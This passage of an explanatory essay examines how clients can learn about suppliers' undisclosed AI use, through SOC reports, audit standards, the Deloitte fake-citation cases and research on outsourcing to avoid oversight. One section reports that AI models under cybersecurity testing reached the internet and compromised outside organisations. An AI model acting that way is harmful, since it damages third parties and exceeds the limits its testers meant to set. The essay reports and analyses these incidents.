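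The table shows what our insurer could learn from the outsourcer's SOC 2 report if the managers had included the agents in the description but kept the vendor carved out.

| Question about the agents | Nearest evidence in the report | What the insurer still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| How many claims do they decide? | Claim volumes, if the managers give any | Who or what decided each claim |
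| What can they pay or refuse? | Tests of who may change the settings | The limits, and whether they are sensible |
| Does a person review their work? | Tests that somebody recorded an approval | Whether that person opened the file |
| Which model and instructions did they use? | Tests that managers approved software changes | The model version that actually ran |
| How often are they wrong? | Tests of processing integrity, if the outsourcer chose that subject | The error rate, and which customers suffer |

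*The AI You Didn't Approve*, an article by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, reaches a similar view. It says a SOC 2 report may be useful evidence but doesn't by itself show how a model is governed or tested, or whether people review its output. The firm sells advice on such risks, so it has a reason to stress them, but its point also counts against SOC 2 reports, a standard accountants' product.

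### How the insurer's own financial auditor uses the report

The insurer's financial auditors work under stricter rules than a purchasing department does. The Financial Reporting Council's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2018), the British version of ISA 402, requires a financial auditor to be satisfied that the supplier's accountant is competent and independent before she relies on the supplier's report. She must also check that the report covers a suitable period and that its tests are relevant to the insurer's accounts, and find out which of the assumed client controls apply and whether the insurer has put them in place. A Type 1 report gives her no evidence that the supplier's controls work.

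ISA 402 also closes part of the gap that carve-outs leave. If the outsourcer's report excludes a fourth party whose services are relevant to the insurer's accounts, the financial auditor must apply the same requirements to the fourth party. She might get its own report, visit it or ask another auditor to visit. If she cannot get enough evidence about a supplier, she has to qualify her opinion on the accounts or decline to give one. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to secure access, and few people in its purchasing department can apply comparable pressure.

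But the financial auditor often won't need to know about the agents. ISA 402 allows her to rely on the client's own checks, whatever controls the supplier has. Its example is a company that outsources its payroll, compares the data it sent with the reports it gets back, and recalculates a sample of the payments. Our insurer could do the same with claims. If the totals agree and the sample is right, the auditor can sign without learning who or what decided the claims.

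Whether a financial auditor pursues errors also depends on their size. Say agents get 1% of their 420,000 decisions wrong, and the average error is £200. Even if all 4,200 errors went in the same direction, they would total £840,000. If the auditor regards anything below £5 million as too small to affect a reader of the accounts, she has little reason to pursue them, even though they affect 4,200 policyholders. Ema and colleagues report that in Japan, where no law requires an audit of AI as such, financial auditors examine controls over an AI system if the company relies on it for its accounts or internal controls and the matter is material.

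The outsourcer's report may also leave out part of the insurer's financial year. If the report ends on 30 September and the financial year ends on 31 December, the last three months have no coverage. An outsourcer that switched on its agents on 1 October would send them about 105,000 of the insurer's claims by the end of the year. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but no accountant has tested that statement. Under the Financial Reporting Council's standard, the financial auditor should consider getting more evidence about significant changes outside the report's period, for instance by extending the tests.

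Under the same standard, a supplier's confirmation is not reliable evidence on its own if the client keeps no independent records, because it only repeats what is in the supplier's own books. An outsourcer's letter stating that agents decide 70% of claims would have this weakness. The standard's remedy is to look for a second source, such as the custodian that holds the investments an investment manager reports. For claims, that source could be the software vendor's logs.

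### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI criteria in SOC reports

A client that wants evidence specifically about AI may ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. EisnerAmper says that, unlike SOC 2 and the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, it specifically addresses the management of AI.

The certifier examines a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. He checks, for example, whether the outsourcer has an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, and corrects problems it finds. An outsourcer that does this properly should have a list of its AI systems, and that list would be more useful to our insurer than the certificate.

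As with other checks on controls, sound procedures don't show how well the agents judge claims. The organisation also defines the scope of the certificate. If the scope includes only the chatbot that answers policyholders' questions, the certificate doesn't cover the claims agents, just as the SOC 2 report didn't. A certificate is usually a page or two long, so the client doesn't see the individual tests and exceptions listed in a Type 2 report.

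Some accounting firms combine the two approaches by adding criteria, which can come from an AI standard, to a SOC 2 examination. This is often called "SOC 2+". It could give clients more information than a certificate does, because the accountant describes her tests of each control. But she can only test the controls that the supplier has, on the systems that it includes. If the control is "a manager approves each new AI system", she will look for the manager's approval of the claims agents and find it, but she won't count the claims.

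Nothing technical prevents the supplier's accountant from checking whether a person or an agent decided each claim. Under ISAE 3402, a group of clients may specify objectives that a supplier's controls must meet. The outsourcer's 40 insurers could jointly demand that one of these objectives cover the accuracy of a person-or-agent field in the monthly claims file. A Type 2 examination would then have to test the controls behind that field. The standard also mentions two other jobs the accountant might do, which are reporting on a client's own transactions and carrying out procedures that the parties agree in advance. If someone requested and paid for such work, she could trace 1,000 claims through the logs and report how many a person had decided. A sample of that size would estimate the true share to within about three percentage points.

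### Who chooses the accountant

The supplier normally hires and pays the accountant who examines it. ISAE 3402 defines her as someone who reports at the supplier's request. She must follow a code of ethics and be independent of the supplier, but she doesn't have to be independent of each client. She also knows the supplier can hire someone else next year.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The regulator there required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

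The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the researchers found that 59% did. If auditors never wrongly failed a plant, then 52 of every 93 plants they passed, or 56%, should have failed.

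The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The plants evidently cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

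This is strong evidence that auditors chosen and paid by the firm they audit can mislead on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often SOC reports are wrong. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeat measurements. A SOC accountant also has more to lose than a small environmental consultancy, since professional bodies can discipline her and clients can sue. But her work is harder to check, because a client rarely has the access needed to repeat a test of the outsourcer's controls, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney with a meter.

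A more extreme possibility is that the report is fake, as has been alleged of Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain compliance reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that an anonymous writer, described as a former client, accused the company of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign certifiers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the writer alleged identical audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls. Delve's founders deny the accusations, calling the writer's posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The company attributes similarities between the reports to standard industry templates.

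The templates fairly answer part of the charge, because honest reports on similar companies share a lot of wording. Identical test results would be harder to explain. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that a finding of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. Suppose a careful accountant finds at least one exception in a fifth of her reports. The chance that 100 independent reports contain no exceptions is 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. But a client with only one of those reports would see nothing odd, since 80% of honest reports would also have no exceptions, so somebody has to compare many reports to notice the pattern.

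According to Mondaq's commentary, such conduct is probably not the norm, but nobody can tell how common it is. Clients can at least look up who signed a report. ISA 402 suggests that a financial auditor ask the accountant's professional body about her and find out whether anyone regulates her. These enquiries take an afternoon and should expose a firm that exists only on paper, but they would do little to reveal that a genuine accountant is lenient with a good customer.

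The repeat measurements in Gujarat are probably the easiest part to copy. If clients chose 3% of suppliers' reports at random and had another accountant repeat some of the tests, an accounting firm that had invented the results in 100 reports would have a 95% chance of having at least one of them checked. The outsourcers' contracts would have to let the second accountant in. A client that discovered an invented test would also have to tell the other clients, which the reports' confidentiality terms may well forbid.

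## What happened when suppliers' use of AI went wrong?

In the best-documented case of a supplier using AI without telling its client, the supplier was producing an assurance report. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that automatically penalise job seekers who fail to meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, so the job resembled an audit of automated decisions.

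The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

### The approved tool and the others

The corrected report disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes the disclosure, which describes a set of tools that the department licensed and hosted on its own account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A reader could easily conclude that a system hosted by the department invented the references.

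Deloitte gave a different account in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. The firm said the employment department had agreed to the Azure tools for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case about "robo-debt", an earlier scheme of automated welfare debts, and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had introduced errors into the citations.

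MyAssist runs in a private cloud that Deloitte manages. An inspector who searched the department's systems would therefore have found the AI use that the department had approved and missed at least part of the use that caused the trouble. (Deloitte did not specify whose ChatGPT account the team used.)

When Deloitte sent the corrected report on 26 September, it wrote that the methodology now recorded the "agreed use" of the department's tools. The letter, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, mentions no other AI tool, so the disclosure, though true, pointed readers to the wrong system.

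### How the errors came to light

The department had looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. Correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that an official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems on 1 July. Nine were broken links, three of which led to a "page not found" error, and the other three problems concerned page numbers. The official did not question in the list whether any cited work existed.

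Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, questioned Deloitte's report. He told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Castanet as *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, that the first error he noticed was a book credited to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. The Australian Financial Review newspaper put questions to Deloitte and the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

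Department staff later went through the references one by one and marked several "unable to find". The report had more than 140 footnotes, so checking them at five minutes each would take about 12 hours. The department could have done this check before paying, but it might still not have revealed the use of AI. One web address in the report ended with the department's own domain name repeated several times with "+2" in between, which looks like source labels copied from a chatbot's answer. The staff marked that reference "accurate", and it may well have been, since AI tools can also find real documents.

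### What the supplier told its client

Deloitte's first explanation was incomplete. On 22 August it told the department in a letter that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper asked about the invented words attributed to the judge, which were in the body of the report. In its proposed press statement, Deloitte said that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It did not mention AI in either the letter or the statement.

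Deloitte did mention AI in its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. It added that it had told the employment department the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. Deloitte later conceded this, according to an Australian Financial Review article that the blog amediadragon (2025) carried as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*. The employment department therefore seems to have learned why its report was wrong from a letter to another department, 11 days after a journalist had asked about it.

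Rishniw also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The whole team had been trained in responsible use, and staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors. An accountant who examined only the design of these controls, as in a Type 1 report, could reasonably have approved them. She would have had to test a sample of projects to find one where the team had not told the client about its use of AI.

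### Did AI only format the citations?

Deloitte maintains that the errors didn't affect its findings, and the department agreed that the substance of the review stood. Rudge was not convinced, because the corrected report sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. He inferred that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

Deloitte's first list of corrections partly supports both sides. Six footnotes cited a nonexistent 2021 book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, the professor at Rudge's university. Deloitte replaced all six with a real chapter that she co-wrote for a book from the same publisher in the same year. A chatbot could produce this kind of error by garbling a genuine reference.

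The correction of a citation to a nonexistent 2012 article by Carolyn Adams, supposedly about lessons from the social security system, is harder to explain that way. Deloitte substituted a 2014 article by Adams from a different journal, about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner, and added a paper by two other writers. This looks more as if somebody looked for support after the claim was already in the report. The team's drafts and prompts might show whether that happened, if anyone kept them, but they would be in Deloitte's files.

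The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected report on 3 October 2025 and replaced it with a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), which carries the report.

### The price of being caught

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that the firm had not followed its review and oversight processes. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, and the employment department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of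 approved suppliers.

The refund alone would be a weak deterrent. If a supplier expected one in twenty such reports to be discovered, a refund of this size would cost it about A$4,900 per report on average. The wider review of Deloitte's government work was probably a greater threat, because the firm has many other public contracts to lose.

Western Australia went further in 2026, suspending Deloitte from most government work for three months and demanding back the full A$166,000 fee for a report on merging three universities, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Officials said the AI-generated errors in the report didn't alter its modelling or main findings, and Deloitte called them minor. It is unclear whether Deloitte had told the state it was using AI, so the case is better evidence of how clients penalise suppliers than of suppliers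 hiding their use of AI.

### The Canadian report

A similar report in Canada went unchallenged for longer. Deloitte had advised the province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors, for just under $1.6 million. The government released the 526-page report in May 2025. In November the Independent, a local news outlet, revealed that it cited made-up papers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor listed as an author of one of them, said the paper didn't exist and that she had worked with only three of the six listed co-authors.

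Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. It stood by its recommendations and promised corrections. As in Australia, the supplier described the AI's role as narrow, and outsiders could not check this. The invented papers mattered somewhat more in Canada because the report used them in its cost-effectiveness analysis. Nobody had announced a refund by late November 2025.

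In both countries the clients were governments that had published the reports, and people working in the relevant fields recognised the false references. A legal dispute can also expose a supplier. Robles (2026) reports in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* that a US appeals board found signs of possible AI use in a contractor's financial papers. The finding is tentative and concerns the contractor's case for payment, not the work it delivered. But an opponent in a payment dispute has a strong reason to read the documents closely, which a satisfied client lacks.

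### Tests that reached real companies

In a case from the summer of 2026, the clients were AI developers that had hired Irregular, a firm that tests the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them.

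The developers pointed to a misconfiguration. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's model internet access. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The two statements are compatible, because a model with internet access can reach outside systems without escaping.

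These clients were in the opposite position to our invented insurer. Meta had built the model, and its supplier, Irregular, controlled the conditions in which it ran. Meta presumably understood the model better than anyone, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, it learned of the breach only when Irregular notified it. Meta was missing a fact about Irregular's set-up, and its knowledge of the model could not make up for that.

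The incidents involving Irregular also weaken the case that AI developers are unusually easy to audit, because some of their models' activity happens at outside testers. An auditor who checked only Meta's own systems could have missed a break-in at another company.

Meta confirmed the incident in early August, but it is unclear when the breach took place. More is known about the timing at Anthropic, whose disclosure PBS covered in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April, so the public may have waited up to four months to learn of them.

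Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved the same evaluation problem Anthropic had already disclosed. One supplier's mistake had affected several clients, so a discovery in one client's tests gave Irregular a reason to re-examine its tests for the others.

Irregular told Meta about the failure unprompted, whereas Deloitte revealed its use of AI only after a newspaper had found the errors. Suppliers evidently do report some problems on their own initiative. But a break-in is harder to hide than a bad footnote, because it has a victim who may notice and complain.

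### A chat agent with access to customer records

The case that affected the most clients was a data theft, not a bad decision by an AI system. The sales software company Salesloft sells Drift, a chat agent that talks to visitors on clients' websites. Many clients had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers copied data using stolen access tokens, the digital keys that let Drift into those records.

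Google's Threat Intelligence Group said the thefts took place between 8 and 18 August and may have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the keys on 20 August. Salesloft later reported that intruders had been in its code repository between March and June.

Clients and Salesforce had logs of the activity, but the attackers appeared in them as Drift, a program with permitted access. Our insurer would have a similar problem if an outsourcer's agent used a claims handler's login.

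The Drift breach is weak evidence about delegation to AI, because stolen keys to an ordinary calendar program would have worked just as well. It is better evidence about how clients rate the risk of their suppliers. A client that thought of Drift as a chat window on its website could easily have rated it low-risk, even though Drift could read the customer database.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

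The Australian case shows that a client can approve and host a supplier's tool without knowing about the supplier's AI. But such cases, however many there are, cannot show how common undeclared use is.

The consulting reports attracted attention because they contained mistakes that an outsider could see. Suppose suppliers write *N* reports and use undeclared AI in a share *u* of them. A share *e* of those contain a visible error, and somebody finds and publicises a share *d* of the faulty ones. The number of cases that reach the public is

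*N* × *u* × *e* × *d*

If suppliers use undeclared AI in 300 of 1,000 reports and 5% of those 300 contain a visible error, 15 reports are faulty. If they use it in only 30 but half of those contain a visible error, 15 are still faulty. When outsiders find one in five of the faulty reports, the public hears of three cases either way, although undeclared use is ten times as common in the first situation.

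The trend in reported errors can also mislead. Suppose undeclared use doubles from 300 reports to 600, while better models and more careful checking cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. The number of faulty reports would fall from 15 to six, and the public would hear of about one. Newspaper coverage would suggest that the problem was going away, because academics would find fewer of the mistakes, such as invented books, that reveal undeclared use. This is a realistic worry because MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

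Public bodies are also over-represented among the known cases. Governments publish many of the reports they buy, and the letters between Deloitte and its client were released under freedom-of-information law. A private company can correct a bad report, negotiate a refund and tell nobody. Our insurer's policyholders would be unlikely to expose the outsourcer's agents, because each policyholder sees only the decision on their own claim.

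Three of the reports came from Deloitte, but that doesn't establish that Deloitte is worse than its rivals. It does a lot of government work, and the first scandal gave journalists a reason to look at its other reports. A fair comparison would require checking a sample of other firms' reports equally closely.

The Australian government's follow-up had a similar weakness. The Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the media, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, an Australian Greens press release. It then wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year to ask whether they had concerns, but agencies could only report problems they had noticed. The department also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". This was a better question, but it relied on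 the supplier to investigate itself.

The government could estimate how many of its consulting reports contain invented references by checking a random sample. If it checked every reference in 100 randomly chosen reports and found no invented ones, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all its reports contained any. At 12 hours a report, this would take one person about eight months. The estimates of undeclared AI use among crowd workers are also more informative than scandals, because the researchers examined a whole group's work and didn't wait for someone to be caught.

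Even that sample would reveal only invented references, and most undeclared AI use probably produces none. To measure undeclared use, a supplier would have to compare its list of projects with the logs of its AI tools and with what it had told each client. Deloitte could presumably do this for MyAssist, but not for a consultant's personal chatbot account.

The table sets out the four cases with the most detail.

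| | Deloitte in Australia | Deloitte in Canada | Irregular | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the client bought | A review of an automated penalty system | Advice on health staffing | Cybersecurity tests of AI models | A chat agent for its website |
| What AI did | Introduced errors while completing citations | Supported some citations, according to Deloitte | Compromised outside organisations during tests | Made no known error; attackers used its access |
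| Who held the records | Deloitte, apart from the approved code tools on the department's account | Presumably Deloitte | Irregular, for the test set-up | Salesloft for the keys; Salesforce and clients for the activity |
| Who found the problem | An outside academic | A news outlet | Irregular notified Meta | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google notified clients |
| How long it took | Seven weeks from the report's date | About six months from release | Up to four months for Anthropic; unclear for Meta | 12 days from the first theft to the cancelled keys |
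| What followed | A refund of A$97,587, two corrected versions and a review of Deloitte's other government work | Promised corrections; no refund announced by late November 2025 | Public disclosures and an investigation by Meta | Salesloft and Salesforce cut off Drift's access |

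## Do firms use suppliers to avoid oversight?

In the Australian case, Deloitte kept its client in the dark. But a client can also gain from knowing little, since an insurer that has never counted its outsourcer's AI decisions has nothing awkward to report. Suppose our invented insurer sends more claims to its outsourcer, and its auditor finds fewer agent decisions than a year earlier. There are three possible explanations:

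- By-product: the outsourcer is cheaper or better at the work, and the insurer loses sight of the claims without meaning to.
- Preferred ignorance: the insurer could find out who or what decides the claims, but would rather not know.
- Rule avoidance: a rule limits the agents that the insurer runs itself, so it moves the claims to a company that the rule doesn't cover.

A firm can have all of these motives at once, and its managers may disagree about which one matters, but the motives call for different remedies. An insurer that accidentally lost track of who decides its claims will probably welcome a monthly file showing who decided each one, while an insurer that prefers not to know won't ask for the file unless someone requires it to. For an insurer that is avoiding a rule, the file will help only if the rule also covers the outsourcer.

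### What would tell the motives apart

Checking a supplier costs money, so a client that never checks may simply be thrifty. A little algebra separates thrift from preferred ignorance. Let *m* be the cost of checking, *q* the chance that the supplier has a problem, *F* the cost of fixing it, *d* the chance that outsiders discover an unfixed problem, and *P* what that discovery would cost the client. If a client that finds a problem has to fix it, checking pays only when

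*m* + *qF* < *qdP*

Suppose checking costs £50,000, the chance of a problem is 20%, and a fix costs £1 million. Outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering an unfixed problem, which would cost the insurer £3million. On average, checking would cost £250,000, including repairs, and not checking would cost £60,000. The insurer would be better off refusing the information even if the outsourcer offered it for free, because repairs would still cost £200,000 on average. Refusing free information distinguishes a client that prefers ignorance from one that only wants to save the cost of checking. This insurer would want the free information only if being found out cost it more than £10 million.

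Economists test whether firms outsource to avoid a rule by comparing firms that the rule covers with firms that it exempts, before and after it takes effect. A rise in outsourcing among covered firms is weak evidence by itself, because outsourcing may have been rising anyway. Suppose large insurers outsource 40% of claims before a rule and 55% after it, while exempt small insurers go from 38% to 45%. The large insurers' share rose by 15 points and the small insurers' by 7, so the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether outsourcing changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years.

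The table shows what each motive would lead a researcher to expect.

| | By-product | Preferred ignorance | Rule avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does work move? | When a supplier becomes cheaper or better | At any time; the client just doesn't ask about it | Around the time of a new rule |
| Which firms are most affected? | Those with the most to save | Those with the most to lose from bad news | Those for which the rule is most costly |
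| What if a supplier offers free information? | The client uses it | The client declines it | The client uses it if that doesn't bring the work under the rule |
| What if the rule is extended to suppliers? | Little work moves | The client starts asking, if ignorance is no longer a defence | Work comes back, or moves beyond the new rule |

### Not knowing and not looking

A study of clothing factories shows that a buyer can lack information that is close at hand. Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* examines a middleman in Asia that places brands' orders with factories and checks the quality of each order. The middleman keeps a list of authorised factories, which have passed a building inspection. Suppliers may subcontract an order but are supposed to tell the buyer. In practice, they did so only when the other factory was on the list.

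In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people, many of them making clothes for well-known brands that said they had placed no orders there. One division of a middleman between buyers and factories then began recording every order that went to an unauthorised factory. Between October 2013 and May 2014 it handled 32,477 orders from 226 factories for 30 buyers, and suppliers sent 36.4% of those orders to unauthorised factories.

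The middleman didn't have to investigate to find this out. Suppliers had always told its quality inspectors where a subcontracted order was, and the inspectors went there to check the clothes, but nobody kept a record until the disaster. This weakens the excuse that supply chains are too complicated to follow. It doesn't prove that the buyers preferred not to know, since they may not have realised that the middleman's inspectors knew where the orders were.

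The practice was also far from random. Of the 226 factories, 128 never sent orders to unauthorised factories, 26 always did and 72 sometimes did. Caro and colleagues estimated what made it more likely, while allowing for each factory's usual habits:

- If a supplier's previous order had gone to an unauthorised factory, the chance that the next one would rose by about 31 percentage points.
- A price 25% below what the factory usually got for that type of clothing raised the chance by at least 3.3 points.
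- Orders for major brands were about 8 points less likely to go astray, though such brands placed only 2.2% of the orders.

The price effect mostly fits the by-product explanation, in which a buyer pushes for a lower price and the supplier protects its margin by using a cheaper factory without telling the buyer. But a buyer might also offer less because it suspects the supplier will do this, which would be closer to preferred ignorance. The researchers tried to rule this out by using the prices of earlier orders to isolate the effect, though they acknowledge that the data are observational.

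They then tested whether a buyer could have predicted which orders would go to unauthorised factories. In one test, they fitted a simple model to the earliest 60% of orders and applied it to the rest, about 43% of which had gone to such factories. Given its error rates, the model would flag about 468 of every 1,000 later orders, about 375 of them correctly, and miss 57 unauthorised ones. By checking only the flagged orders, fewer than half of the total, a buyer could therefore have found 87% of the unauthorised ones. The predictions depended mostly on the factory's history. Without it, the model was right 58% of the time, hardly better than assuming that every supplier obeyed the rules (57%).

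These results come from one division of one middleman, which mostly served lesser-known North American brands. An unauthorised factory isn't necessarily unsafe. The suppliers had no reason to hide anything, because they didn't know about the new records and faced no penalty. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can lead suppliers to put effort into hiding instead of complying. Predictions based on honest answers might then stop working.

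Companies can remain ignorant of their supply chains even when a law requires them to investigate. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act (2010) obliges companies to assess whether minerals in their products could be financing armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or nine neighbouring countries. Companies had more than three years to prepare. *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (Kim and Davis, 2016) analysed all the reports filed in 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year, to find what distinguished companies that could vouch for their supply chains from those that couldn't. Kim and Davis reported in Harvard Business Review (2017) that 80% of companies didn't know whether their products contained conflict minerals.

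*Conflict Minerals and Firms' Ignorance over Their Supply Chains* (The Journalist's Resource, 2016) describes research that tested four kinds of explanation: the company's complexity, its leverage over suppliers, the intricacy of its supply chain, and its public prominence. The researchers found that internationally diversified companies and those with large, dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products free of conflict minerals. This favours the explanation that firms' ignorance is a by-product of complexity, because complexity would make the minerals harder to trace even for a company that wanted to know.

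But many companies don't seem to have looked very hard. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, found that only about 7% reported strong due diligence in their 2014 conflict minerals reports. Even if all of that 7% were among the 80% that didn't know, more than nine-tenths of the 80% (73/80) didn't report strong due diligence. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not cover exactly the same companies.

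A company may reasonably put little effort into a search it expects to fail. Sarfaty also blames immature international norms for checking supply chains, which is a more innocent explanation than a preference for ignorance. However, The Journalist's Resource notes that the law doesn't make companies stop buying minerals from conflict areas. A company could therefore report that it didn't know and carry on as before, while one that found a problem would have to explain itself to customers. In terms of the inequality above, the law made companies report on their checks but did little to raise the cost of not knowing.

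We can't tell from the conflict minerals reports how much of this ignorance was deliberate. Companies wrote the reports themselves, and every company in the sample was subject to the same law, so there was no exempt group for comparison. A researcher would learn more by offering some companies a free trace of their minerals and seeing how many accepted.

### The fissured workplace

David Weil, an economist who enforced federal wage law under President Obama, gave an influential explanation of why large companies outsource work in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014). He argues that investors press companies to concentrate on what earns them most, such as a brand or product design. The companies pass other work to contractors, franchisees and staffing agencies, which compete on price and become the legal employers. But the lead company still needs consistent results, so it sets detailed standards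 and monitors whether the contractors meet them.

In one of Weil's examples, a hotel cleaner follows the brand's standards for preparing rooms, but a separate management company supervises and pays her, and a third company may own the building. If she is underpaid, the brand can say that it isn't her employer.

The lead company in this account can monitor its suppliers closely when it wants to. It may inspect the pillows in every room but not know what the cleaner earns. An auditor of AI could look for the same contrast. If the insurer tracks its outsourcer's settlement times to the minute but has never asked how many claims the agents decide, its contract gives it access to records and it has chosen which ones to use. This doesn't prove that the insurer prefers not to know, because slow claims bring complaints and it has an ordinary reason to measure speed. But it does make "we can't see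 inside our supplier" a poor explanation for not knowing how many claims the agents decide.

The main objection to Weil is that much of what he calls fissuring is ordinary specialisation. A cleaning company may be better than a hotel brand at hiring and training cleaners, and a brand that outsourced for this reason would do so even if the law held it fully responsible for the cleaners' wages. We therefore cannot infer a client's motive from poor conditions at its contractors. Weil accepts that outsourcing can have good business reasons, and he explains it by a combination of cost, control and liability. This makes his theory realistic but hard to test, because any mixture of the three could explain a rise in outsourcing.

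A firm's reason for outsourcing matters less to someone who only wants to find the work. An auditor who looks only inside an insurer will miss a claim sent to a supplier, even if the insurer had a good reason to send it. The reason matters a great deal to someone designing a rule, because a firm that outsources for skill won't bring the work back when the rule changes.

### When a rule stops at the firm's edge

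Some of the best-known evidence on rule avoidance comes from home loans in the United States. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators imposed tougher requirements on banks, but many didn't apply to shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) studied four increases in the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, lawsuits over mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders.

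These burdens varied by area because the affected banks did more business in some than in others. In all four tests, banks retreated more where the burden was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. This is what we would expect if banks were avoiding rules, although some of the pressure came from courts rather than rules.

Slides from what appears to be an earlier version of the study compare 3,117 counties. Shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more of the market where banks had average exposure to lawsuits than where they had none. When Buchak and colleagues controlled for big banks' market share in each county, the coefficient fell by about two-thirds, which implies a gain of 2.3 points. Big banks faced many of the lawsuits and may also have been retreating for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the 6.5 points was due to the lawsuits.

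The researchers' published model attributes roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier version put regulation's share at up to 55% and technology's at 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The split evidently depends on the model. Sarto and Wang (2023) instead attribute the growth to falling interest rates. Banks can borrow cheaply from depositors, but this advantage over other lenders shrinks when rates are low. In a later paper, Buchak and colleagues themselves found that disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

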